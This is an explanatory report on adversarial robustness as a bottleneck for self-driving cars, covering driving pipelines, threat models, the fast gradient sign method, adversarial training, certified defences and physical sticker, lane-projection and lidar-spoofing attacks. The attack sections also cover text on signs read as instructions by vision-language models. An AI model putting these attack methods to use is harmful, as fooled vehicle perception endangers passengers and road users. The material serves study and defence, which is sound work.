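# Robustness as a bottleneck for self-driving cars and other AI systems that face adversaries

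## What is robustness, and where does a self-driving car depend on it?

In machine learning, robustness is how well a system keeps performing when its inputs differ from its training data. Inputs can differ by accident, as when snow sticks to a road sign, or because someone changed them deliberately, as when a person puts a sticker on the sign to fool a camera. Robustness matters most where errors can hurt people and someone may want to cause them, and both are true of self-driving cars. The cars carry people at speed through surroundings that no training set fully covers, and anyone at the kerb can alter what their sensors record.

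The bottleneck claim is that weak robustness limits where people can safely use self-driving cars and other AI systems that face adversaries, more than weak performance on ordinary inputs does. The question to test is whether this still holds in late 2026, when robotaxis (ride-hailing cars designed to drive without a human driver) already carry passengers.

### One stop sign, from lens to brake

When a self-driving car approaches a junction with a stop sign, its software traditionally works in stages, each of which passes its result to the next. *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 study by Dede, Naydenov and colleagues for two European Union bodies, describes the sequence in detail.

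A self-driving car first has to detect a stop sign with its sensors. A camera records colour and texture, so it can pick up the sign's red paint and the word on it. Lidar, which measures distance with reflected laser light, gives the sign's shape and position but not its colour. Radar measures the motion of other vehicles and works well in bad weather, but it is poorly suited to stationary objects. A car with all three therefore still relies on its cameras to read the sign. Some cars also carry a detailed map. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a post by Alphabet's robotaxi company, describes the map as one more input beside the sensors. The map can show a permanent stop sign in advance, but not a temporary one that a road crew put up that morning.

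The next step is detection, in which a neural network finds the part of the image that contains the sign and assigns it a class, such as "stop" or "keep right". A neural network is a model with many numerical parameters, which a training algorithm adjusts until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Older systems instead used hand-written descriptions of colour and shape, but networks recognised more signs and so replaced them. However, Dede and colleagues point out that the usual networks compress the image as they process it, which can lose small objects such as signs, and that stickers, low sun and heavy rain all make recognition worse.

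Tracking then links the detections from one video frame to the next, so that the software treats repeated sightings of a sign as one sign, at one place, that the car is approaching. Prediction estimates where things that can move, such as a van on the crossing road, will be over the next few seconds.

Planning has three layers. A route planner searches a road map for a route to the destination. A behaviour planner chooses a sequence of actions, such as stopping before the junction, watching the crossing traffic, waiting until the way is clear, and turning. A motion planner turns that sequence into a path the car can physically follow. Control, the last stage, converts the path into braking and steering, and corrects errors by comparing the commanded speed with the measured speed.

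In 2021, self-driving cars used neural networks mostly in the early stages of this chain. Dede and colleagues judged learned planning too immature for commercial cars and found no learned controllers in them either. Their assessment of planning is now out of date. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes learned models that fuse the sensor data, predict what other road users will do and generate the car's own path.

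### Merging the steps

*Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how an error in perception grows as it passes through the separate stages of a driving system. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), engineers also tune a detector to score well on detection, which is only loosely related to driving well, and each handover discards information that the next stage might have used.

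End-to-end systems are the response. In the narrow sense, one network turns camera images into steering commands, as in PilotNet, which learned to steer from recordings of human drivers. But Guan and colleagues warn that people now use "end-to-end" much more broadly. Many current designs keep recognisable intermediate results, such as objects, lanes and predicted movements, and train all the parts together to improve the final path. Such a system may still represent the stop sign as a separate object, but training now rewards the detector for being useful to the planner.

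Waymo's current design combines a fast component, which fuses camera, lidar and radar data, with a slower vision-language model, which has learned from both images and text and interprets unusual scenes. The fast component is needed because milliseconds count when something appears from behind a parked car, according to Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov, quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Both components feed a decoder that proposes a path, and a separate onboard layer checks the path against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it.

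Companies disagree about how much of this is necessary. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, objected to relying on a single end-to-end system because "even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate". He was talking about his competitors, so his remark deserves somewhat less weight. Tesla, unlike Waymo, builds its driving system around cameras alone, without lidar or radar.

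### Three kinds of difficult input

In *Machine Learning Robustness*, Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024) make "keeps performing" measurable by calling a model robust if a stated range of changes to its inputs lowers its performance by no more than a stated tolerance. A claim of robustness therefore has to specify both the changes and the tolerance. For example, a sign reader might lose no more than two percentage points of accuracy in light fog but perform very poorly in snow. One simple score is accuracy on the changed inputs divided by accuracy on the clean ones. If a model reads 98% of signs correctly in clear weather and 88% in fog, its score for fog is about 0.9.

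The changes that matter on the road fall into three cases.

- **Natural corruption.** Weather or a technical fault degrades the sensor data. Snow covers half of the stop sign, or a camera fails. Ben Braiek and Khomh give the example of a model whose training images came from a region where it rarely snows.
- **An unfamiliar situation.** The sensors work perfectly and the scene is strange. Waymo's example is a burning vehicle on the road ahead. The lanes beside it may be physically clear, so a system that only checks for free space could drive past the flames, when the sensible thing is to take another route or turn round.
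- **Deliberate manipulation.** Someone alters the input so that the model gets it wrong. Dede and colleagues added a sticker-like pattern to an image of a "keep right" sign, and their recognition model classified it as "priority road". An input of this sort is an adversarial example, usually one that a person would still read correctly.

The first two cases are both forms of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in the training data and the conditions in use. Manipulation can look exactly like either. For example, testers sometimes imitate snow on a sign by replacing part of the sign's image with white pixels, and a vandal could produce the same image with white tape. But the vandal could try different positions for the tape until one fooled the car, whereas snow lands by chance.

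### Average case and worst case

That difference in how the change arises calls for two different measurements. Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its correct label and $\Delta$ for the set of changes under consideration. Average-case error is the chance of a mistake when the change $\delta$ comes at random from some distribution $D$ over that set:

$$\Pr_{x,\ \delta \sim D}\left[f(x+\delta) \neq y\right]$$

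Worst-case error is the share of images for which at least one change in the set causes a mistake:

$$\Pr_{x}\left[\text{there is a } \delta \in \Delta \text{ with } f(x+\delta) \neq y\right]$$

The second number can never be smaller than the first, and it can be much larger. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to place a small sticker on a stop sign, and the model misreads each sign for exactly one of them. Stickers placed at random will fool the model once in 1,000 attempts on average, so its accuracy is 99.9%. An attacker who knows the bad position for each sign will use it every time, which reduces the same model's accuracy to zero. A real camera image allows far more than 1,000 small changes, and attackers have methods for finding a harmful one without trying them all.

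The gap widens as a car approaches a sign, because the car records the sign in many frames. If errors occurred independently in one frame out of 1,000, the tracker would have dozens of good frames to outweigh the rare bad one. But a well-placed sticker or fog is present in every frame and can cause the same error repeatedly, so multiplying single-frame error rates doesn't give the car's chance of missing the sign.

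### What the attacker knows

A worst case needs limits on what the attacker can do, because an attacker who can remove a road sign can defeat any system that reads signs. Security researchers set these limits with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, wants and can change.

They discuss the attacker's knowledge most. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its parameters, and can calculate which changes will do the most damage. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Grey-box attacks lie in between. For instance, the attacker may know the training data or the family of models. An attacker with no access to the target can still build or download a substitute model, attack that, and hope the same attack works on the target. It often does when the models are similar, and Dede and colleagues describe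 substitutes as the usual basis for black-box attacks.

What the attacker can change matters as much. An attacker needs access to the car's computer to edit the pixels that reach the network. A printed sticker can be used without that access, but it has to work from many distances and angles and in changing light. The attacker's aim matters too, because making the detector miss the stop sign is a different task from making it read the sign as a speed limit. An attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack causes the intended error, means little unless all these details are reported with it.

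### Errors by the model and errors by the car

A claim of robustness also means little unless we know whether the researchers counted the errors of one component or of the whole car. Missing a stop sign is a component-level failure by the detector, and it does not always lead to the system-level failure of driving through the junction without stopping. In *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri stress that a small early error can grow into dangerous behaviour by the vehicle, because perception feeds planning and control with little human oversight. But the car may still stop if the map contains the sign, if the tracker has kept it from earlier frames, or if there is a van in the junction. A sticker that fools a sign detector in 90% of trials might therefore make a car run the sign in 90% of approaches, or in none.

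The distinction is less clear in narrow end-to-end systems. A network that maps pixels directly to steering produces no separate sign detection to check, so a tester can only observe what the car does.

### Who is driving, and where

The harm a system-level failure can do depends on whether a person is ready to step in. SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers, provides the standard vocabulary in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which defines six levels of driving automation.

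| Level | Name | Who drives while the feature is on | Who deals with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | The person | The person |
| 1 | Driver assistance | The person, with help on steering or speed | The person |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | The person, with help on steering and speed | The person |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The system | A person who must be ready to take over |
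| 4 | High driving automation | The system, within set conditions | The system |
| 5 | Full driving automation | The system, in all conditions | The system |

The levels describe the role a feature's design gives the human, regardless of what the human actually does. Someone who falls asleep while using a Level 2 feature is still the driver by this definition. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, makes the same distinction in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Level 2 systems require a driver who stays fully engaged at all times, while "automated driving systems" begin at Level 3. A driverless robotaxi is a Level 4 system.

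The "set conditions" in the table are the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and hours a driving system is designed for. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that runs only inside a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide, describes the level and the domain together as a promise that the developer makes to the public. A company can also use the domain to make its system more robust, for example by excluding snow if the system cannot handle it. This works less well against manipulation, because someone can place a sticker meant to fool the system where conditions are within the domain, such as on a dry road at noon.

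A driverless car can still rely on a human for help. SAE International describes a Level 4 vehicle that stops for a large object in its lane. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, recognises the object as an empty bag and instructs the vehicle to continue. The assistant can help because the vehicle stopped. If the software misclassifies a stop sign without detecting a problem, the vehicle will not request help, and at Level 4 nobody on board is responsible for noticing the mistake.

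## Why can neural networks be fooled, and why has it not been fixed?

A fooled network often gives no sign that anything is wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) tested a neural network on images of handwritten digits that they had altered but that people could still read. The network got 89.4% of them wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%, so rejecting low-confidence answers would probably have caught few of the errors.

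Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are easy to fool because they behave too much like simple linear models. Researchers had only recently discovered adversarial examples, and had suspected almost the opposite, that networks responded too irregularly to their inputs or had fitted their training data too closely.

### Small changes that add up

A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. For an image, the inputs are the brightness values of the pixels, and the sum is a score for a class such as "stop sign". Suppose an attacker may change each value by at most $\varepsilon$. Changing the value $x_i$ by $\eta_i$ moves the score by $w_i\eta_i$, where $w_i$ is its weight. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker lowers every value with a positive weight and raises every value with a negative one. All the terms then push the same way, and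 the score moves by

$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, n$$

where $n$ is the number of values and $m$ is the average absolute weight.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose a linear model's weights have an average absolute value of 0.01, and let $\varepsilon$ be 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image. Changing every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers the model's score for "stop sign" reduces that score by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the model converts its score into a probability with the logistic function, this can lower the probability of "stop sign" from 95% to about 5%, although no value has changed by more than one brightness step.

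Random changes of the same size do almost nothing, because the positive and negative terms mostly cancel. If the weights are all about equally large, the typical shift is $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$, which is about 0.015 here. The shift an attacker can cause is therefore 388 times as large as the typical random one, and that factor, $\sqrt{n}$, grows with the resolution of the image.

Real networks are not linear, but engineers build them largely from parts that nearly are, because such parts are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into an attack, the fast gradient sign method. It calculates how the network's error $L$ responds to each input value, and moves each value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the error:

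$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\right)$$

The calculation takes one backward pass through the network. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), this single step produced error rates of 63% to 69% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs used to test image recognition. Later attacks take many smaller steps and recalculate the direction each time, which causes more errors.

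Random changes cancel out, which also explains why training on noisy images protects so poorly against attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained their digit network with two kinds of noise, and it still misclassified 86.2% of attacked digits with one and 90.4% with the other.

The arithmetic shows that many tiny changes can add up if the weights respond to them, but it doesn't explain why training produces weights that respond to patterns no person would notice.

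### Useful patterns that people cannot see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) proposes that neural networks can be fooled because they use any pattern that helps predict the label, including patterns that mean nothing to people. They use such patterns because training rewards only accuracy.

They define a feature as any function $g$ that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the object looks. With two classes labelled $y = -1$ and $y = +1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

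$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot g(x)\right] \geq \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still does so after the worst change that the attacker is allowed to make:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta \in \Delta}\; y \cdot g(x+\delta)\right] \geq \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature helps a network classify images, but tiny changes to the pixels can make it misleading. For example, a faint texture that tends to accompany stop signs may be just as predictive as their outline. The outline survives such changes, but an attacker can reverse the texture without anyone seeing a difference.

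The evidence is an experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Ilyas and colleagues made tiny changes to each training image until a standard network assigned it a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the image with that class. A picture that was plainly a dog might now carry the label "cat". They trained a new network on only these apparently mislabelled pictures. It classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, against 95.3% for a network trained on the original data and 10% for guessing. The visible content of the training pictures had almost nothing to do with their labels, so the new network must have learned mainly from the invisible changes. In a harder version, all the images in a class received the same wrong label, so every dog became a "cat" and the visible features pointed to the wrong answer. The network trained on these pictures still classified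 43.7% of ordinary images correctly.

Ilyas and colleagues also built training images that kept only the features used by an attack-resistant network. Ordinary training on those images produced a fairly resistant network, so part of the vulnerability comes from the data. This would also explain why attackers can succeed with a substitute model, since two networks trained on similar data will probably pick up the same invisible patterns.

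*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that non-robust features are useful in general, because Ilyas and colleagues extracted them from one kind of network, trained on labelled images. Non-robust features also can't be the only cause of adversarial examples, since Ilyas and colleagues themselves mention some that another researcher built without using them.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write that the field still has no consensus on the mechanism. They propose superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting features overlap. On ordinary inputs few features are active at once, so the overlaps cause little interference. An attacker can slightly activate many overlapping features, and the interference adds up as the small pixel changes did above.

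Gorton and Lewis tested this in toy networks that had to represent 100 features with only 20 internal values. More superposition made the networks easier to attack, and training them on attacks reduced the superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 survey, reports a more than threefold increase in vulnerability in such models, but is cautious about treating superposition as the cause. In a real image network, Gorton and Lewis could only measure superposition indirectly and could not change it to test its effect.

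The disagreement matters because the two explanations imply different remedies. If networks are vulnerable because they use real but fragile information, making them robust means giving up that information, and accuracy should fall. If they are vulnerable because their features are crowded together, a larger network might have room to keep its features apart.

### Shortcuts, and why snow is a different problem

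Shortcut learning helps explain failures in bad weather. A network learns a rule that works throughout its training data but depends on something incidental. Non-robust features are a poorer explanation for these failures, because snow isn't designed to exploit a network's weak points.

Suppose that nearly every training picture of a temporary stop sign also shows orange cones. A network can then do well partly by recognising cones. Its developers won't notice this shortcut, because the test pictures usually come from the same collection and show cones too. The error appears only when a road crew puts up a sign without cones. Shortcuts can also be more general. Ilyas and colleagues cite 2019 work by Robert Geirhos and others, who found that networks trained on ImageNet lean towards texture, and that making them rely more on shape improved both accuracy and robustness. A network that recognises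 a stop sign by its texture will have trouble when snow sticks to it, even if the octagon is still obvious.

Trying to remove a shortcut can produce a narrower one. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) trained networks to classify photographs overlaid with semi-transparent geometric patterns. This training carried over to patterns with other shapes but not other colours. The networks had apparently learned to ignore certain colours rather than overlays in general.

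More varied data can stop a network from relying on a shortcut. If developers add enough pictures of signs without cones, cones stop predicting signs. A non-robust feature is harder to remove this way, because it keeps predicting the label in every new batch of ordinary pictures and fails only when an attacker interferes.

### Training on attacked images

The most obvious defence is to put the attacker into the training. In adversarial training, the developer attacks each training image and then adjusts the network to classify the attacked version correctly. Formally, ordinary training chooses parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average error, and adversarial training minimises the average of the worst error within the allowed set of changes:

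$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L\left(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\right)\right]$$

Developers cannot solve the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so they approximate it with a short attack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used ten steps in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Each step moves every pixel value by 2/255 in the direction that increases the network's error, then limits the total change from the original to 8/255. The network trains on the resulting image, which changes its parameters, and the next attack targets the updated network.

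Adversarial training partly works. In experiments on digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut the error rate on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the remaining mistakes still had an average confidence of 81.4%. The method has improved considerably since then, but it takes a lot of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that the ten attack steps multiply the computation for each round of training by nine. Their best network trained on 500 million samples, mostly synthetic, to classify pictures into ten classes.

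That network still classified 73.71% of test images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The previous best on this measure, called robust accuracy, was about 71%. Its accuracy on clean images was 93.68%, whereas the best ordinary networks get almost all of CIFAR-10 right. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites a network with about a billion parameters that reached 83.9% on clean ImageNet images and 71% under attacks with changes of up to 4/255. More recent refinements have added a few points. *S2O* (2026), for instance, reports gains in robust accuracy of 2.2 and 3.4 points for two networks on a small subset of ImageNet.

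The trade-off between robustness and accuracy on clean images looks like a strong tendency rather than a law. Ilyas and colleagues analysed a simple mathematical case in which the trade-off is unavoidable, because the most accurate classifier relies on fragile information. They also describe a closely related case in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training fails to find it. Some experiments also show the trade-off, but adversarial training slightly improved Goodfellow and colleagues' results on clean digits, and the method in *S2O* raised both clean and robust accuracy. The trade-off is still awkward for a carmaker, who would have to accept more mistakes on ordinary signs every day in return for protection against rare attacks.

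A more basic limit is that adversarial training prepares a network for the changes in $\Delta$ but doesn't guarantee robustness to others. A network trained on changes of 8/255 to every pixel has not been trained on a bright sticker that completely covers a small part of the image. Zaremba and colleagues point out that a developer can't know in advance every change an attacker might try.

Adversarial training also does not teach a network to classify images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, took four adversarially trained ImageNet networks and used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two of them confidently disagreed. One might label a picture a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. On pictures designed to make a given network disagree with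 another, its label matched a person's choice about half the time, no better than chance, while the majority choice of other people matched 85% to 87% of the time. The comparison is harsh because the pictures targeted these networks' weak points. But 17 other robust networks, which were not used to create the pictures, also agreed with people less often (67.3%) than people agreed with each other (81.3%).

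### A guarantee, for very small changes

Unlike adversarial training, randomized smoothing offers proof, within limits, that a stronger attack won't succeed. The software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer.

The proof rests on overlap. The noisy copies form a cloud around the original image, and an attacker who changes the image moves the cloud. If the move is short compared with the spread of the noise, the old and new clouds largely coincide, and the vote cannot change much. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class, and $p_B$ the probability for the runner-up. Let $\Phi^{-1}$ convert a probability into the matching point on a standard bell curve, so that 90% becomes about 1.28. A change of length $\lVert\delta\rVert$, the square root of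 the sum of the squared changes, can at worst lower $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ by $\lVert\delta\rVert/\sigma$ and raise $\Phi^{-1}(p_B)$ by the same amount. The winner is safe until the two meet, which happens at the length

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius $R$ is about 0.64, so no change to the input with length less than $R$ can alter the answer.

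But a radius of 0.64 is small. A sticker that changes 1% of the image's 150,528 values by 0.5 each makes a change of length about 19, roughly thirty times the radius. Even the earlier attack, which moved every value by a single brightness step, makes a change of length about 1.5, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. Covering the sticker at the same probabilities would take noise with a standard deviation of about 15, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, which would make the picture unrecognizable.

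The proof doesn't cover changes outside the radius, which may or may not fool the network. Smoothing also multiplies the computing needed for every frame, because the software has to classify many copies of it, and a car has only milliseconds to do this.

### Defences against stickers

A sticker changes a few pixels a lot and leaves the rest alone, so the length of the change is a poor way to describe it. Patch defences therefore assume that the attacker can do anything inside one small region and nothing outside it.

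One family of these defences uses voting, and it can give a guarantee against the kind of sticker that smoothing could not cover. The software cuts the image into overlapping vertical strips, classifies each strip separately and counts the votes. If the image is 224 pixels wide and a 20-pixel-wide strip starts at every column, wrapping round at the edge, there are 224 strips. A square patch 22 pixels wide covers about 1% of the image and touches at most 41 of them. At worst, it moves 41 votes from the winner to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by 82. If the winning class leads by more than 82 votes, no patch of that size can change the answer, whatever somebody prints on it.

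This defense reduces accuracy because each vote is based on a strip less than a tenth as wide as the image, and a strip through a stop sign may show little more than red paint and half a letter. The guarantee also depends on the assumed number and size of the patches. With two such stickers, the lead would have to exceed 164 votes out of 224. A distant sign may be no bigger than the assumed patch, in which case an attacker could cover all of it.

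Another family of defences covers part of the image with a blank mask and classifies what remains, trying the mask in many positions. If one position hides the sticker, the classifier's answer there depends only on unaltered pixels, and the defence needs a rule for picking that answer out from the others. Versions that need less computation train a detector to find suspicious patches and mask only those. But an attacker can design a sticker that fools the classifier and also evades the detector, so these versions lose the guarantee.

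### Why so many defences failed

Defences without a proof of robustness have often failed. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. The same year another group found that combining several weak defences did not make a strong one. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that a common kind of defence gave what they called a false sense of security.

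It is easy to mistake a defence that only blocks the usual attacks for one that makes the network robust. Most attacks follow the gradient, which indicates how the network's error changes as each pixel changes. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before passing the image to the network. A tiny change to a pixel now usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and the attack has nothing to follow. The attack fails in tests, and the defence looks excellent. But the network still has all its old weak points. An attacker who knows about the rounding can calculate the gradient as if it weren't there, build the attack on a substitute model, or try changes and keep the ones that work.

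An attack designed around a particular defence in this way is called an adaptive attack, and it has become the fair test of any new defence. Some researchers now avoid using gradients altogether. The image search that Reznik and colleagues used needs only the networks' outputs, so hiding the gradients does not affect it.

The attacker also has the advantage of moving second. The developer must commit to a defence that covers every permitted change, and the attacker can then study it and look for a single change that works. Attacking also takes far less computing than defending. In his doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Meyers (2025) finds that attackers can often generate adversarial examples in time proportional to the size of the task. He also finds that the usual measures of robustness are poor predictors of performance under real attack, which makes it hard for developers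 to know whether a defence has helped.

In a 2024 talk quoted by Zaremba and colleagues, Carlini said that the field "wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere". That is a little harsh, because adversarial training has held up. A network trained this way can keep 74% of its answers under a standard attack, while an ordinary one keeps almost none. But the 74% is for tiny pictures in ten classes, with changes too small to see, which is a far easier problem than a street scene.

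### What larger models and more data achieve

Scale has improved much else in AI, and it also improves robustness to natural shifts, though slowly. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 image models, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, against noise, blur, artistic renderings, pasted objects and overlaid patterns. They measured how often a change turned a correct answer into a wrong one. On average, ten times as much training data lowered that rate by 3.2 percentage points, and ten times as many parameters lowered it by 13.4. The two effects are hard to separate completely because the larger models also tended to have more training data.

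The curve fitted to data size suggests that another ten-point improvement would take about 1,500 times as many images, and the largest collection already has 22 billion. The choice of images seems to matter more than their number. The best model in the test, DINOv2-G, was trained on a carefully selected collection and had a failure rate of 10.3%, and models trained on about 155 times as much data did no better. People still do better than the models on at least some of these tasks. Six volunteers classified more than 93% of pictures correctly even under the heaviest overlay, where the accuracy of most models in the same test had fallen sharply.

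Zimmerli and colleagues call all these changes attacks, but none was optimised against the model under test, so the results are closer to average-case error. Worst-case error is much harder to reduce. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on attacked images and fitted curves to the results. They estimate that matching human accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024, and that accuracy would level off near 90% no matter how much computing was used. Better training methods could reduce the computation needed, and the estimate extrapolates far beyond the networks they trained.

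The 90% ceiling turned out to reflect flaws in the test more than limits of the networks. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network, and often got them wrong too. Some of the images no longer showed a recognisable object, and others now looked like a different one. If people got all the other images in the test right, their overall accuracy would also be about 90%. After the team removed the 727 images it judged invalid, the network's score rose from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rose to about 96%. So the benchmark exaggerates how far networks are behind people, but a large gap remains.

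GPT-4, a general model that could also interpret images, did surprisingly well in the same exercise. It identified 44% of the images that had fooled the specialised network, which would put it at about 85% overall if it got the rest right. This doesn't establish that general ability brings robustness, because the attacker had aimed at a different network. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that the figure doesn't show how GPT-4 would do against an attack on itself.

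Zaremba and colleagues found that training language models at a larger scale had brought limited improvement in robustness, if any, unless developers also trained them against attacks. Attacks on superhuman Go programs had already shown that a highly capable system can still have large gaps in its robustness.

### Can a model think its way out?

The best reason to expect capable models to solve the problem comes from reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Developers can let them reason for longer. Zaremba and colleagues, at OpenAI, gave two such models arithmetic problems with inserted text meant to make them answer "42" or some other wrong number. In many cases, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. Nobody had trained the models against these attacks, and reasoning also improves ordinary performance, so there was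 no trade-off between robustness and performance.

The results for images were weaker. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) report in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that attacks using images altered to fool a different model succeeded against a version of o1 46% of the time with little reasoning and 39% with the most. They suggest that reasoning helps only if the model can make sense of the altered input in the first place. If the model has already mistaken a weevil for another insect, its reasoning will start from that mistake.

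McDonald and colleagues tested this on three related models with different amounts of adversarial training. They altered pictures to make the model include a chosen sentence in its description, then added an instruction to ignore text in the image. The table shows the attacker's remaining difficulty after 300 steps. Higher numbers mean a more resistant model.

| Model | Adversarial training | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
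|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Some | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Extensive | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The instruction greatly helped the model that was already robust but did not help the other one. A newer reasoning model with about 20 billion parameters showed the same pattern. Extra reasoning barely protected it until McDonald and colleagues retrained the part that processes images, and then it helped considerably. Differences in model size did not explain the results.

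To make the most robust model call a football a cube, the attack had to change the picture until the ball actually looked more like a cube. That is progress if the attacker needs to stay hidden, but it is less reassuring on a road, where people may mistake a visible sticker for ordinary vandalism.

The leading companies have since replaced the models in these experiments with far more capable ones, which may well do better on the same pictures. But a white-box attack needs the model's parameters, which those companies mostly keep private, so good results from outside testers may only show that nobody has tried the strongest attack. If McDonald and colleagues are right, stronger reasoners will also still need adversarial training, because better reasoning makes that training more valuable.

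Cars also have little time to correct mistakes. The slower vision-language model in Waymo's design might have a second or two to re-examine an odd-looking sign as the car approaches, but it has no time to reason about a pedestrian the fast component failed to detect.

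## Can an attacker make a real car drive wrongly?

Researchers have been able to fool the sign reader of a production car since at least 2019. Making the whole car drive wrongly is considerably harder, because an attack that fools a detector still has to get past all the software between the detector and the brakes. The difficulty also depends on which mistake the attacker wants the car to make.

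### What physical attacks exploit

Road signs are the most studied target. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) printed speed-limit signs with grey blotches that a driver might take for wear. They had no access to the car's software, so they designed the blotches against their own network, tried about 1,500 versions on a second network and printed only the most promising. On a test track, about 40% of the printed signs fooled a production car's sign reader, and those that worked did so on almost every lap. The sign reader either reported the speed limit the team had chosen or, unexpectedly, froze for about a minute. However, the 40% figure covers only signs already selected as promising, and they recorded the sign reader's output, not how the car drove.

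Patterns on the road can mislead the software that finds the lane. Morgulis and colleagues report that Tencent's Keen Security Lab found that stickers on the road could make a Tesla's lane detector register a false lane, although the lab had not shown this in real driving conditions. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) cites later work by Takami Sato and others, in which road patterns made a lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver would have had time to react.

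Projected images work because projected lines look like painted ones on camera. Nguyen and colleagues projected false lane lines in front of a small robot car that drove at walking pace and steered using a single camera, with no second sensor and no defences. The lines changed its steering value by 0.27 on average. An attacker who was already inside the software and overwrote the steering commands changed it by 0.72. The projection barely affected the processing load or the frame rate, because the network was working as designed on false lines, so a monitor that checks for overloaded software would not detect the attack. The figures measure the change in steering and don't show whether the car left the track.

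Lidar times returning laser pulses, so an attacker who fires a laser at the sensor at the right moment can add points where there is no object. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists lidar, cameras and radar among the sensors that researchers have spoofed or jammed. Most of these results concern sensors and the models that process their data rather than whole vehicles. The whole-vehicle experiments described below attack cameras.

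Vision-language driving models give attackers one more opening, because they can read. An ordinary sign detector registers a board with an unfamiliar sentence on it only as a shape, but a vision-language model may treat the sentence as an instruction. It sometimes has to, because a driver should obey a temporary board that says the road is closed. A false board in the same style would be hard to tell from a real one. The evidence for this risk is thin, since the only attack on such a model among the driving studies below used patterns rather than words.

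### Why the simulated car stopped anyway

Hiding a stop sign from a detector matters only if the car then fails to stop. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* that earlier studies of object-hiding attacks had counted the detector's errors and ignored the rest of the car. They tested five pairings of a published sticker attack with a detector, each in a complete simulated car.

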